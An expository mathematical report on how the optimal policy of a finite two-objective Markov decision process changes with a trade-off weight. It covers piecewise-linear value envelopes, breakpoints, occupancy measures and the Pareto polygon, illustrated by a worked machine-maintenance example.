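# How the optimal policy of a finite Markov decision process depends on the weight between two objectives

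## Markov decision processes with two objectives and one weight

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a decision-maker who acts repeatedly in a system that changes partly by chance. In each period the system is in some state, the decision-maker picks an action and collects a reward, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. The model dates from the late 1940s and the 1950s, when researchers used it for business problems such as managing an inventory (Grand-Clément, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2026). *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) lists later uses in robot control, medical treatment, elevators, power systems and water supply.

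The basic model has one reward, but many real problems have two objectives that conflict. For example, a vehicle should arrive soon and burn little fuel. *Value of Communication in Goal-Oriented Semantic Communications* (Luo, Li and Pappas, 2025) studies a sensor that should keep a distant receiver well informed while transmitting seldom. A common approach is to treat the second objective as a quantity to keep small, multiply it by a weight, subtract it from the first and maximise the difference. Sometimes, though, nobody can choose the weight in advance. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that trades commuters' time against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes from day to day. Its planners would want to work out, once, the best policy for every possible price.

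With finitely many states and actions, the best achievable weighted total is a piecewise-linear function of the weight. The policy that achieves this total is piecewise constant, so one policy stays optimal over a whole interval of weights until a breakpoint, where another becomes optimal. A small change in the weight nearly always changes the total without changing which policy is optimal.

### States, actions and policies

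A finite Markov decision process has a finite set of states and, in each state s, a finite set of actions. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Each action brings a reward r(s, a) and, when there are two objectives, a cost c(s, a). If the reward also depends on the next state, replacing it with its average over next states does not change any expected total. A discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies a reward once for each period of delay.

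We use the example of a machine that is either Good or Worn throughout. The reward is the machine's output, and γ = 1/2. All transitions are deterministic to keep the arithmetic short, but the theory does not require this.

| State | Action | Output | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | slow | 2 | 0 | Good |
| Good | medium | 2.5 | 0.5 | Good |
| Good | fast | 6 | 1 | Worn |
| Worn | run | 3 | 2 | Worn |
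| Worn | repair | 0 | 1 | Good |

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind, a deterministic policy, assigns one fixed action to each state, for example "fast when Good, repair when Worn". A randomised policy assigns each state a probability for each action, so the operator might toss a coin to choose between slow and fast whenever the machine is Good. A history-dependent policy can use everything that has happened so far, for instance "repair only after three periods of running Worn", and it may also randomise.

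There are infinitely many policies of the last two kinds, but the machine has only 3 × 2 = 6 deterministic ones. Every finite process has finitely many deterministic policies, but their number grows fast because it is the product of the numbers of actions in each state. A process with 20 states and two actions in each has 1,048,576 deterministic policies.

### Adding up rewards over time

The expected discounted return of a policy π from a starting state s is

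V(π, s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s,

where E is the expectation over the random states and actions that π produces. The discounted cost C(π, s) is the same sum with c in place of r. Grand-Clément mentions an old reading of the discount factor that makes it less abstract: after each period the process ends with probability 1 − γ, and nothing comes afterwards. On that reading, an owner scraps the machine with probability one half at the end of every period.

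For a deterministic policy nobody has to sum the infinite series. The return from a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected return from the next state, which gives one linear equation per state:

V(π, s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(π, s′), with the sum over all next states s′.

Because γ is below 1, this system always has exactly one solution. Take "fast when Good, repair when Worn". The equations for output are

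V(Good) = 6 + ½ V(Worn) and V(Worn) = 0 + ½ V(Good).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives V(Good) = 6 + ¼ V(Good), so V(Good) = 8 and V(Worn) = 4. The cost equations are C(Good) = 1 + ½ C(Worn) and C(Worn) = 1 + ½ C(Good), so C(Good) = C(Worn) = 2. Direct summation confirms this, since the policy incurs a cost of 1 in every period and 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

The same calculation for all six policies gives these returns:

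| When Good | When Worn | V from Good | C from Good | V from Worn | C from Worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | run | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| slow | repair | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| medium | run | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| medium | repair | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| fast | repair | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| fast | run | 9 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

Starting from Good, the six policies yield only four distinct pairs (V, C): slow (4, 0), medium (5, 1), fast with repair (8, 2) and fast with run (9, 3). A machine that starts Good and never runs fast never becomes Worn, so the action chosen for Worn does not affect its returns. V and C below are the returns from Good unless another starting state is given.

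Discounting favours the near future. Where that is inappropriate, as in a communication network that runs for years, the usual alternative is the long-run average return:

lim (1/T) E[ r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) ] as T grows without bound.

This limit always exists under a deterministic policy, or any other policy whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states this for every finite chain, including periodic ones. "Fast, then repair" is periodic because the machine alternates between Good and Worn. The probability of finding it Good therefore does not converge, but the average output converges to (6 + 0)/2 = 3 and the average cost to 1. Under a history-dependent policy, the running average can keep oscillating without converging. For this reason, Luo and Pappas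 (2026), who minimise costs, define the long-run average in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* by the limit superior, roughly the highest level to which the running average keeps returning.

The long-run average can also depend on the starting state. Under the policy "slow when Good, run when Worn", the machine never leaves the state it starts in, so its average output is 2 if it starts in Good and 3 if it starts in Worn. Many results on average returns exclude this case by requiring the process to be unichain, meaning that under every policy the system ends up in the same single group of states wherever it starts. The machine is not unichain, which is one reason this report mostly uses discounted returns.

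### One reward, one policy for every start

Suppose for a moment that only one reward matters. It is not obvious that the search for a best policy can ignore coin tosses and memory, but it can. For discounted returns, some deterministic policy is optimal among all policies, history-dependent ones included, and the same policy is optimal from every starting state at once. Its returns v(s) are the unique solution of the Bellman equation,

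v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ], for every state s.

Any policy that picks a maximising action in each state is optimal. If the machine's owner cares only about output, the solution is v(Good) = 9 and v(Worn) = 6. In Good, slow gives 2 + 4.5 = 6.5, medium gives 2.5 + 4.5 = 7 and fast gives 6 + 3 = 9. In Worn, run gives 3 + 3 = 6 and repair gives 0 + 4.5 = 4.5. The maxima equal v(Good) and v(Worn), which confirms the solution, and the optimal policy is fast in Good and run in Worn.

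Grand-Clément's proof treats the right-hand side of the Bellman equation as an operation that turns one list of state values into another. If two lists differ by at most d in any state, their images differ by at most γd, so repeated application makes all lists converge to a single list v that the operation leaves unchanged. If a policy takes a maximising action in each state, v satisfies the linear system for its return. That system has only one solution, so v is the policy's return. Any other policy, however complex, that acts for one period and then receives v(s′) as a final reward gets at most v(s), because v(s) is already the maximum over actions and a random choice among actions only averages their values. Repeating the argument gives the same bound over H periods, with the final reward multiplied by γ to the power H. This last term vanishes as H grows, so the other policy gets at most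 v(s) in total.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a unique optimal policy. If two actions tie for best in some state, either is optimal, and so is any random choice between them. A policy can also be optimal from one starting state and poor from another. For example, slow with run minimises cost from Good, where it costs nothing because the machine never wears. From Worn, the same policy costs 4, compared with 1 for slow with repair.

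Deterministic policies also suffice for long-run averages. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) cites the standard theorem for unichain processes. *Vector Bellman Theory* shows that, without the unichain assumption, one deterministic policy attains the best average from every starting state, even when the transition probabilities are uncertain.

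### The weighted return

With two objectives, define the weighted return

J(π, λ) = V(π) − λ C(π), for a trade-off weight λ of at least 0.

The weight is an exchange rate. At λ = 1.5, one unit of cost is worth one and a half units of output, and the owner will accept any change that saves cost on better terms than that. Since expectations add, the weighted return is itself an ordinary discounted return:

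V − λC = E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ c(sₜ, aₜ) ) ], with the sum over all periods t.

For any fixed λ, a process with two objectives is equivalent to one with the single reward r − λc, so the theory of the Bellman equation applies. This equivalence requires both sums to use the same discount factor.

At λ = 1.5, the machine's one-period rewards become 2 for slow, 1.75 for medium, 4.5 for fast, 0 for run and −1.5 for repair. The values v(Good) = 5 and v(Worn) = 1 solve the Bellman equation, because the best action in Good is fast, worth 5 (slow is worth 4.5 and medium 4.25), and the best action in Worn is repair, worth 1 (run is worth 0.5). Fast with repair is therefore now optimal. The table of returns gives the same weighted return from Good, 8 − 1.5 × 2 = 5.

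Under a fixed policy, V and C are fixed numbers, so J is a straight line in λ. The optimal weighted return is the upper envelope of these lines, meaning the highest line at each weight. For the machine, the optimal policy is fast with run up to λ = 1, where 9 − 3λ equals 8 − 2λ. Fast with repair is then optimal up to λ = 2, where 8 − 2λ equals 4, and slow is optimal beyond that. Luo, Li and Pappas prove the corresponding result for their sensor, that the optimal transmission frequency is a step function of λ and the optimal policy stays the same between breakpoints. They minimise the sum of an estimation cost and λ times a transmission cost, so their optimal total is the lowest line at each weight. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) therefore describes the optimal total as piecewise linear and concave, whereas the maximum of V − λC is piecewise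 linear and convex.

### The same trade-off in other notations

The weighted sum appears in several forms in the literature. Work on safe reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error under a limit on some cost, uses a form very close to V − λC. *SHAPO* (2026), for example, uses V − λ(C − β), where β is the limit. For a fixed λ, the extra term λβ is the same for every policy, so it does not change which policy is best.

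Roijers and colleagues use two weights that sum to 1, which for two objectives gives (1 − w)V₁ + wV₂. Both returns here are things to maximise, so V₁ = V and V₂ = −C. For w below 1,

(1 − w)V − wC = (1 − w) [ V − (w / (1 − w)) C ].

When w < 1, the factor 1 − w is positive and multiplies every policy's total, so the best policy at w is the best policy at λ = w/(1 − w). Equivalently, w = λ/(1 + λ), which increases from 0 towards 1 as λ grows from 0, so the breakpoints change position but keep their order. The machine's breakpoints at λ = 1 and λ = 2 become w = 1/2 and w = 2/3. The endpoint w = 1, where output no longer counts, corresponds to no finite λ.

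A third form is V − C/R. TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, uses it for an artificial agent that receives a penalty for its impact on the world, where a larger R makes the agent bolder. Here λ = 1/R, so the machine's breakpoints are at R = 1 and R = 1/2. As R increases, the optimal policies appear in the reverse of their order for increasing λ, from slow to fast with run.

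The change of variable matters when trying a grid of weights. Values of λ from 0 to 1 take up half of the w axis, and all values above 1 share the other half. A breakpoint at λ = 99 is at w = 0.99, so an evenly spaced grid of ten or twenty weights can easily miss the interval beyond it. The change of variable can also change the shape of the graph. Each policy's total is still a straight line when plotted against w, as (1 − w)V − wC, but when plotted against R, the total V − C/R is a curve whenever C is above zero. The optimal total is then no longer piecewise linear, though the optimal policy is still constant between breakpoints.

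## Why the best value is a chain of straight pieces

As λ rises, the machine's best total is first 9 − 3λ, then 8 − 2λ, then a constant 4. In every finite Markov decision process, the best total is likewise a chain of straight pieces, because each policy's weighted return is a straight line in λ and a single finite list of policies contains an optimal policy for every weight.

### One straight line for each policy

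For a fixed policy and starting state, the weighted return is a straight line in λ. This is because the weight affects only the rewards and, as Grand-Clément notes, a policy's return is linear in the rewards. The value line has height V at λ = 0 and slope −C.

Randomised and history-dependent policies also have value lines, so there are infinitely many lines, and the maximum of infinitely many lines can be a curve. Suppose that for every t from 0 to 1 some policy had V = 2t − t² and C = t. The best total for λ between 0 and 2 would then be (1 − λ/2)², which has no straight stretch.

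In a finite process this cannot happen, because at each weight some deterministic policy is optimal among all policies. The optimal policy may differ from one weight to the next, but it always comes from the same finite list. The best total is therefore

v(λ) = max over deterministic policies π of [ V(π) − λ C(π) ].

*Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (Sun and Pappas, 2026) proves the long-run average version with the same two steps. Its scheduler decides which of several sensors may transmit. The problem is to minimise costs, so the best total at each weight is the lowest of finitely many lines.

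### The highest of finitely many lines

The function v is continuous, because the maximum of finitely many continuous functions is continuous.

It is also convex: between any two weights, its graph lies on or below the straight segment joining the two end values. To see this, take a weight λ = (1 − t)λ₁ + tλ₂ between λ₁ and λ₂, and let π be optimal at λ. Since the value line of π is straight,

v(λ) = (1 − t) J(π, λ₁) + t J(π, λ₂) ≤ (1 − t) v(λ₁) + t v(λ₂).

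The inequality holds because π may be worse than the best policy at λ₁ and at λ₂. For the machine, v(0.5) = 7.5 and v(2.5) = 4, which average 5.75, while v(1.5) = 5.

Finally, v is piecewise linear. Two distinct lines cross at most once, so finitely many distinct lines have finitely many crossings. Between neighbouring crossings the order of the lines does not change, so the same line is highest throughout.

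The only thing this argument uses about Markov decision processes is the finite list. *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (Nemesch, Ruzika and colleagues, 2025) treats shortest paths, spanning trees and matchings in the same framework, with one objective plus a parameter times another.

Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) instead derive the result from the Bellman equation, for any number of objectives, in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. For each state, they group the weights by which action is best there, then overlay these groupings. Within each resulting group, the best action in each state is the same for all weights. The state values therefore solve a single linear system in which the weights appear only in the rewards, so the values are linear in the weights. With p states and q actions in each,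 there are at most q to the power p groups, which is also the number of deterministic policies.

A proof by successive approximations needs more care. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* starts from a piecewise-linear function, shows that each round of an iterative solution method produces another one, and passes to the limit. The conclusion is correct for the paper's finite model, but the argument is incomplete. The number of pieces could grow at every round, and a limit of such functions can be a smooth curve, just as polygons with more and more sides approach a circle. The limit preserves convexity (or concavity, when minimising), but proving that the number of pieces is finite still requires the finite list of policies.

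### A policy that drops out never returns

Suppose a policy π is optimal at two weights, λ₁ and λ₂. For any other policy σ, the difference J(σ, λ) − J(π, λ) is a straight line in λ. It is at most zero at λ₁ and λ₂, so it is at most zero at every weight between them. Hence π is optimal at those weights too, and the weights at which it is optimal form an interval, possibly empty or a single point.

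An owner who finds that fast with repair is optimal at λ = 1.2 and at λ = 1.9 therefore doesn't need to test the weights in between. If the optimal policies at two weights differ, however, a third policy may be optimal between them. For example, fast with run is optimal at λ = 0.5 and slow is optimal at λ = 2.5, but fast with repair is optimal at λ = 1.5.

With more than one weight, the same argument applies along any straight line between two weight settings. The weights at which a policy is optimal then form a convex region instead of an interval. Nemesch and colleagues call this the policy's critical region.

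### Output and cost fall together

Take two weights λ₁ < λ₂ and a policy that is optimal at each, with returns V₁ and C₁ at λ₁, and V₂ and C₂ at λ₂. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own weight:

V₁ − λ₁C₁ ≥ V₂ − λ₁C₂

V₂ − λ₂C₂ ≥ V₁ − λ₂C₁

Adding the inequalities cancels V₁ and V₂ and leaves

(λ₂ − λ₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0.

Since λ₂ − λ₁ is positive, C₂ is at most C₁. The inequality at λ₁ then gives V₁ − V₂ ≥ λ₁(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0, so the first return cannot rise either. As λ increases, the machine's optimal pairs (V, C) from Good are (9, 3), then (8, 2), then (4, 0).

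Rearranged, the same two inequalities also bound the terms of the exchange:

λ₁(C₁ − C₂) ≤ V₁ − V₂ ≤ λ₂(C₁ − C₂).

When an increase in the weight λ changes the optimal policy, the output given up per unit of cost saved lies between the old weight and the new one. For a switch at a breakpoint, this ratio equals the value of λ there. Moving from (9, 3) to (8, 2) at λ = 1 gives up one unit of output per unit of cost saved, and moving from (8, 2) to (4, 0) at λ = 2 gives up two. Each switch therefore gives up more output per unit of cost saved than the one before. Beyond the last breakpoint, the optimal policy has the lowest achievable cost and, among policies with that cost, the highest output.

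Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, prove that both returns fall in this way for long-run averages, again with reward minus λ times cost. Kawai and Katoh (1987), in *Variance Constrained Markov Decision Process*, derive the same result from the optimality inequalities for a decision-maker who weighs the average reward against the average of its square. Beutler and Ross add that the optimal total also falls, but this depends on their assumption that costs are never negative. If C could be negative, raising λ might raise the total, although V and C would still never rise.

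The result concerns total cost, and the choice in a single state can move the other way. This can happen in a restless bandit, which has an active and a passive action in each state and can change state under either. *Indexability of Finite State Restless Multi-Armed Bandit and Rollout Policy* calls a bandit indexable if the set of states where the passive action is optimal only grows as the subsidy for that action rises.

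Not every bandit has this property. *Near-optimality for infinite-horizon restless bandits with many arms* (2022) constructs one in which, with no charge for activity, the active action is optimal in state A but not in state B. At a higher charge, it becomes optimal in B and stops being optimal in A. This is consistent with the inequalities above, because an active step now can spare the controller many active steps later.

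### Crossings below the top

The upper envelope records only which policy is best. The full ranking of policies changes more often. For the machine started in Good, the four distinct lines are 9 − 3λ, 8 − 2λ, 5 − λ and 4, and they give these rankings:

| Weight | Policies from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | fast with run, fast with repair, medium, slow |
| 1 to 5/3 | fast with repair, fast with run, slow, medium |
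| 5/3 to 2 | fast with repair, slow, fast with run, medium |
| 2 to 3 | slow, fast with repair, medium, fast with run |
| above 3 | slow, medium, fast with repair, fast with run |

The ranking changes at λ = 1, 5/3, 2 and 3, but the best policy changes only at 1 and 2.

K distinct lines form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair crosses at most once, so the ranking changes at no more than K(K − 1)/2 weights. The machine's four lines form six pairs but cross at only four weights, because two pairs cross at λ = 1 and two more at λ = 2.

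The limit on changes of the best policy is much lower. Each line is highest on at most one interval, so there are at most K such intervals and K − 1 changes between them. The machine has two changes instead of the possible three because medium is never best. Its line lies below 8 − 2λ up to λ = 3 and below 4 from λ = 1 onwards. For a process with 20 states and two actions in each, the two limits are about 550 billion ranking changes and 1,048,575 changes of the best policy. The section "How many breakpoints there can be" covers how close real processes can come to the second figure.

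A crossing below the top line can still matter if the best policy becomes unavailable. Suppose the owner can't repair because the spare parts have run out. The remaining lines from Good are 9 − 3λ, 5 − λ and 4, and the owner should switch from fast with run to slow at λ = 5/3. With repair available, that crossing changed only which policy was second best.

### Ties, duplicate lines and slopes

At a breakpoint, at least two policies with different returns are optimal. At λ = 1, fast with run and fast with repair both have a weighted return of 6 from Good. Choosing between running and repairing by coin toss is also optimal, with an expected cost between 2 and 3. The cost of an optimal policy is therefore a single number except at a breakpoint, where it can take any value in a range.

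Inside an interval, v(λ) = V − λC, so the slope of the envelope is minus the optimal cost. The slope jumps from −3 to −2 at λ = 1 and from −2 to 0 at λ = 2. Sun and Pappas show that the slopes of the lines that touch their envelope at a breakpoint without crossing it fill exactly the range spanned by the tied policies' costs.

Beutler and Ross obtain the slope by comparing two weights. If the weight rises by η, keeping the old policy would lower the total by η times its cost, so the best total falls by at most that much. Comparing the new policy with itself at the old weight shows that the best total falls by at least η times the new cost. With C(λ) for the cost of an optimal policy at λ,

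η C(λ + η) ≤ v(λ) − v(λ + η) ≤ η C(λ).

Between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5, for example, the machine's best total falls by 2.5, which is between the new cost of 2 and the old cost of 3. As η shrinks, the two bounds meet wherever the optimal cost does not jump. Beutler and Ross allow infinitely many actions, so they can say only that the slope equals minus the cost at almost every weight. With finitely many actions, the exceptions are the finitely many breakpoints.

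We can therefore read both returns off the envelope. Since v(1.4) = 5.2, v(1.6) = 4.8, and there is no breakpoint between the weights 1.4 and 1.6, the slope there is −2. So the cost is 2, and the output is v(1.5) + 1.5 × 2 = 5 + 3 = 8.

A line can also touch the envelope at a breakpoint and nowhere else. With long-run averages instead of discounted returns, the lines are 2 for slow, 2.5 − 0.5λ for medium and 3 − λ for fast with repair. All three meet at λ = 1, with value 2. Medium's optimality interval is that single point, so a list of policies that covers every weight can leave medium out.

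Other policies have the same value at every weight, so they share one line. Starting from Good, the policies "slow with run" and "slow with repair" both give a level line at 4. The same thing happens in Kawai and Katoh's replacement problem, which has two intermediate stages of wear. A policy that replaces the system at the earlier stage never reaches the later one, so two of their four deterministic policies produce the same behaviour. Roijers and colleagues distinguish the set of all policies that are optimal for some weight from a coverage set, which needs only one optimal policy for each weight and so can drop duplicates.

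With duplicates, "the optimal policy stays fixed" can mean only that some policy stays optimal throughout each interval. A program that breaks ties at random could still alternate between slow with run and slow with repair without passing any breakpoint.

### One set of intervals for every starting state

So far the starting state has been fixed. From another state, each policy has a different line, and the envelope may have different breakpoints. Even so, a single division of the weights works for all states.

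Each state's envelope has finitely many breakpoints, and there are finitely many states, so the breakpoints of all the envelopes together form a finite set. Let λ₀ be any weight strictly between two neighbouring breakpoints in this set. By the theorem for a single reward, some deterministic policy π is optimal at λ₀ from every state. For each state s, the value line of π never rises above the envelope for s and touches it at λ₀. The envelope is straight between the two breakpoints, and two straight lines that touch at an interior point without crossing must coincide, so π is optimal from every state throughout the interval. By continuity, π is also optimal at the endpoints.

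The combined breakpoints of all the states divide the range of weights into at most as many intervals as there are deterministic policies. If one policy were optimal from every state on two separate intervals, it would also be optimal from every state at all weights between them, so no breakpoint could lie there. Therefore, no two intervals share an optimal policy.

From Worn, the machine's distinct lines are 6 − 4λ for any policy that runs, 4 − 2λ for fast with repair, 2.5 − 1.5λ for medium with repair and 2 − λ for slow with repair. Their ranking changes at λ = 1, 4/3, 7/5, 2 and 3. These weights are not the same as those for Good, but the best line changes at the same two weights from both states. From Worn, 6 − 4λ is highest up to λ = 1, 4 − 2λ from there to λ = 2, and 2 − λ after that. Fast with run, fast with repair and slow with repair are therefore optimal from both states on the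 three intervals, respectively.

Slow with run cannot replace slow with repair on the last interval. The two policies have the same value from Good, but from Worn at λ = 3, slow with run is worth −6 and slow with repair is worth −1. This is why Roijers and colleagues warn that whether a policy belongs in a coverage set can depend on the starting state.

The two states can have different breakpoints. If the machine had no fast setting, the owner starting from Good would switch from medium to slow at λ = 1, and the owner starting from Worn would switch from run to repair at λ = 4/3. Neither state's envelope bends at the other's breakpoint. Together, the two breakpoints divide the values of λ into three intervals. Medium and run are best up to 1, slow and run from 1 to 4/3, and slow and repair above 4/3.

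If a coin toss decides whether this machine starts Good or Worn, the best expected total is the average of the two envelopes. This average bends at both weights. The envelopes are convex, so their slopes can only jump upwards, and a bend in one cannot cancel a bend in the other.

Collecting breakpoints state by state also works for some parameters that do not produce straight lines. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) varies how strongly a decision-maker dislikes uncertain totals, and finds that the full set of breakpoints is the union of the sets for individual states. But the value functions involve exponentials, and in practice the number of breakpoints between two parameter values cannot be known in advance.

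The same argument works for long-run averages, because at each weight some deterministic policy is again optimal from every state. In the scheduling problem of Sun and Pappas, the envelope is the same from every starting state, although the lines for individual policies are not. A scheduler that permanently stops updating one source leaves the receiver with whatever estimate it last had, so that policy's average cost depends on the starting state. The same is true of the machine, where the policy "slow with run" averages 2 from Good and 3 − 2λ from Worn. The best average from either state is still 3 − λ up to λ = 1 and 2 for larger λ, because the owner can always move the machine from one state to the other.

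## The polygon of achievable returns and the policies at its corners

The pair (C, V) determines a policy's value line, so we can also draw the policy as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and output on the vertical axis. If we include randomised and history-dependent policies, the points for a finite process fill a convex polygon, and every corner is the point of a deterministic policy. For the machine started in Good, the corners are (0, 4), (2, 8), (3, 9) and (1, 5).

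### How often a policy takes each action

The polygon comes from a larger shape that records how policies spend their time. The occupancy measure of a policy gives, for each state s and action a, the expected discounted number of times the policy takes a in s:

x(s, a) = Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), with the sum over all periods t.

Both returns are weighted sums of these numbers:

V = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) and C = Σ x(s, a) c(s, a).

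Under "fast with repair", the machine is Good in periods 0, 2, 4 and so on, so x(fast) = 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3 and x(repair) = ½ + ⅛ + … = 2/3. Therefore V = 6 × 4/3 = 8 and C = 4/3 + 2/3 = 2, as before.

The numbers x(s, a) have to satisfy one flow constraint for each state s′:

Σ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a).

The left side sums over the actions in s′ and is the discounted time spent there. On the right, μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, and the last term, summed over all states and actions, is the flow arriving from the period before. For the machine started in Good, the two constraints are

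x(slow) + x(medium) + x(fast) = 1 + ½ [ x(slow) + x(medium) + x(repair) ]

x(run) + x(repair) = ½ [ x(fast) + x(run) ].

Conversely, every non-negative solution x is the occupancy measure of some policy. Grand-Clément shows that one such policy chooses action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σ x(s, b). If the sum is zero, the policy never reaches s and can take any action there. For example, x(slow) = 1, x(fast) = 2/3 and x(repair) = 1/3 satisfy both constraints. The corresponding policy runs slow with probability 3/5 and fast with probability 2/5 when Good, and always repairs when Worn. It has V = 6 and C = 1.

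Finding the best policy at weight λ is therefore a linear program, meaning the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints:

maximise Σ x(s, a) [ r(s, a) − λ c(s, a) ], subject to the flow constraints and x(s, a) ≥ 0.

The weight λ appears only in the function to maximise, so the set of feasible x stays the same as λ changes. As Grand-Clément points out, a policy's return is not linear in its action probabilities, because random choices in two states introduce products of those probabilities. Working with x avoids this difficulty.

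For long-run averages, x(s, a) is the fraction of periods in which the policy takes a in s. The fractions sum to 1, and the flow constraints become balance constraints:

Σ x(s′, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a), for every state s′.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) credits this linear program to Manne (1960). For the machine, the balance constraints reduce to x(fast) = x(repair), because in the long run it wears out as often as the owner repairs it.

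The constraints do not include the starting state, so if the process is not unichain, a deterministic policy may not be at a corner of the set of solutions. For example, if a coin toss decides the starting state, the deterministic policy "slow with run" has x(slow) = x(run) = ½, which is halfway between the solutions x(slow) = 1 and x(run) = 1. Luo and Pappas exclude such cases by assuming a unichain process.

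### Why the corners are deterministic

The feasible x form a polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces. A corner, or vertex, is a point of the polytope that does not lie between any two others.

*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a short proof that, for discounted returns, the corners of the set of occupancy measures are exactly the measures of deterministic policies. Suppose the measure of a deterministic policy lay between two different measures. It is zero for every action the policy does not take, and since the other two cannot be negative, they must be zero there too. Both then belong to policies that take the same actions in every state they reach, so they cannot differ. Conversely, for every corner, some reward function is maximised only there. Every reward function has an optimal deterministic policy, so the corner must belong to a deterministic policy.

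*The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* (2012) uses a second proof, which counts positive entries and applies when the process can start in any state. With n states there are n flow constraints, so a corner has at most n positive entries. Each state has at least one, because the process spends some time there, so each state has exactly one. Different deterministic policies therefore correspond to different corners.

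If the machine always starts in Good, this one-to-one match fails. The policies "slow with run" and "slow with repair" never reach Worn and have the same occupancy measure, and so do the two policies with medium. The six deterministic policies therefore give four corners. The polytope is three-dimensional because it has five variables and two equations, so with four corners it is a tetrahedron. The same duplication occurs when the process stops after a fixed number of periods. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (Mifrani and Noll, 2025) removes it there by the convention that a policy takes action 1 in any state it cannot reach at that time.

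History-dependent policies add no points outside the polytope. Luo and Pappas prove this for long-run averages by contradiction. If some policy had frequencies outside the region spanned by the deterministic ones, a plane would separate its frequencies from that region. With the plane's coefficients as one-period costs, the policy would do better than every deterministic policy, which is impossible.

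### From the polytope to the polygon

Every point x of the polytope is a weighted average of its corners. Because the returns (C, V) are linear in x, the returns at x are the same weighted average of the returns at the corners. The achievable returns are therefore all the weighted averages of the finitely many pairs (C, V) of deterministic policies. They form a convex polygon, or a segment or a single point if the pairs all lie on one line.

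Each corner of the polygon comes from a corner of the polytope, but many corners of the polytope can end up inside the polygon or along its sides. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) gives an example with a single return, so the polygon shrinks to a segment. After one step the process is in one of m states, with probabilities proportional to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and in each state the decision-maker chooses a reward of 0 or 1. With m = 3 the probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the eight deterministic policies have totals 0, 1/7, 2/7, …, 1, of which only 0 and 1 are endpoints. In general, the 2^m deterministic policies have distinct totals, and all but two of these totals lie strictly inside the segment.

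When the machine starts in Good, all four corners of the tetrahedron become corners of the polygon, which is a parallelogram. Four of the tetrahedron's six edges become the parallelogram's sides, and the other two become its diagonals.

### Slopes and weights

At weight λ, all policies with the same weighted return J lie on the line V = J + λC, which has slope λ and meets the vertical axis at height J. The best policy is at the last point where a line of slope λ touches the polygon as it moves upwards. At λ = 1.5, that point is (2, 8), and the line meets the axis at 8 − 3 = 5, the optimal weighted return.

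As the line becomes steeper or flatter, it touches the polygon at the same corner until it is parallel to a side, and then the contact moves to the other end of that side. The side from (0, 4) to (2, 8) has slope (8 − 4)/2 = 2, and the side from (2, 8) to (3, 9) has slope (9 − 8)/1 = 1. These slopes are the machine's breakpoints, so fast with repair, the policy at the corner between the two sides, is optimal for all weights from 1 to 2. At each breakpoint, every point on the side with that slope is optimal.

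| Against the weight | In the plane of returns |
|---|---|
| value line of a policy | point (C, V) |
| optimal weighted return at λ | height at which the highest line of slope λ meets the axis |
| optimality interval of more than one weight | corner on the upper side |
| breakpoint | slope of a side |
| crossing of two value lines | slope of the segment joining two points |

The last row also explains the crossings below the envelope. The segments joining pairs of the four points have slopes 1, 1, 2, 2, 5/3 and 3. The weights 1 and 2 each occur twice because opposite sides of a parallelogram are parallel, and the diagonals give 5/3 and 3.

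Luo and colleagues prove this correspondence for long-run averages, including, under some conditions, when there are infinitely many states. In their sensor problem, the corners at the two ends of a side are deterministic policies, one optimal just below the breakpoint and the other just above it. They call the slope of the side the value of communication because it measures how much one more unit of transmission reduces the estimation cost. Both quantities are costs, so the curve slopes downwards and they use the absolute value of the slope.

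### Policies that no weight selects

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good in both returns and better in one. The Pareto front consists of the achievable pairs that no policy dominates. For the machine, it is the upper boundary of the polygon, from (0, 4) through (2, 8) to (3, 9). A policy's returns lie on the front exactly when the policy is optimal for some positive weight.

At λ = 0, an optimal policy can be dominated. For example, with long-run averages, running the worn machine forever gives an output of 3 at a cost of 2, while the fast-with-repair policy gives the same output at a cost of 1.

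No deterministic policy dominates medium, at (1, 5), because slow produces less, and fast with repair and fast with run both cost more. But an owner who tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between slow and fast with repair has an expected cost of (0 + 2)/2 = 1, the same as medium, and an expected output of (4 + 8)/2 = 6, one unit more than medium.

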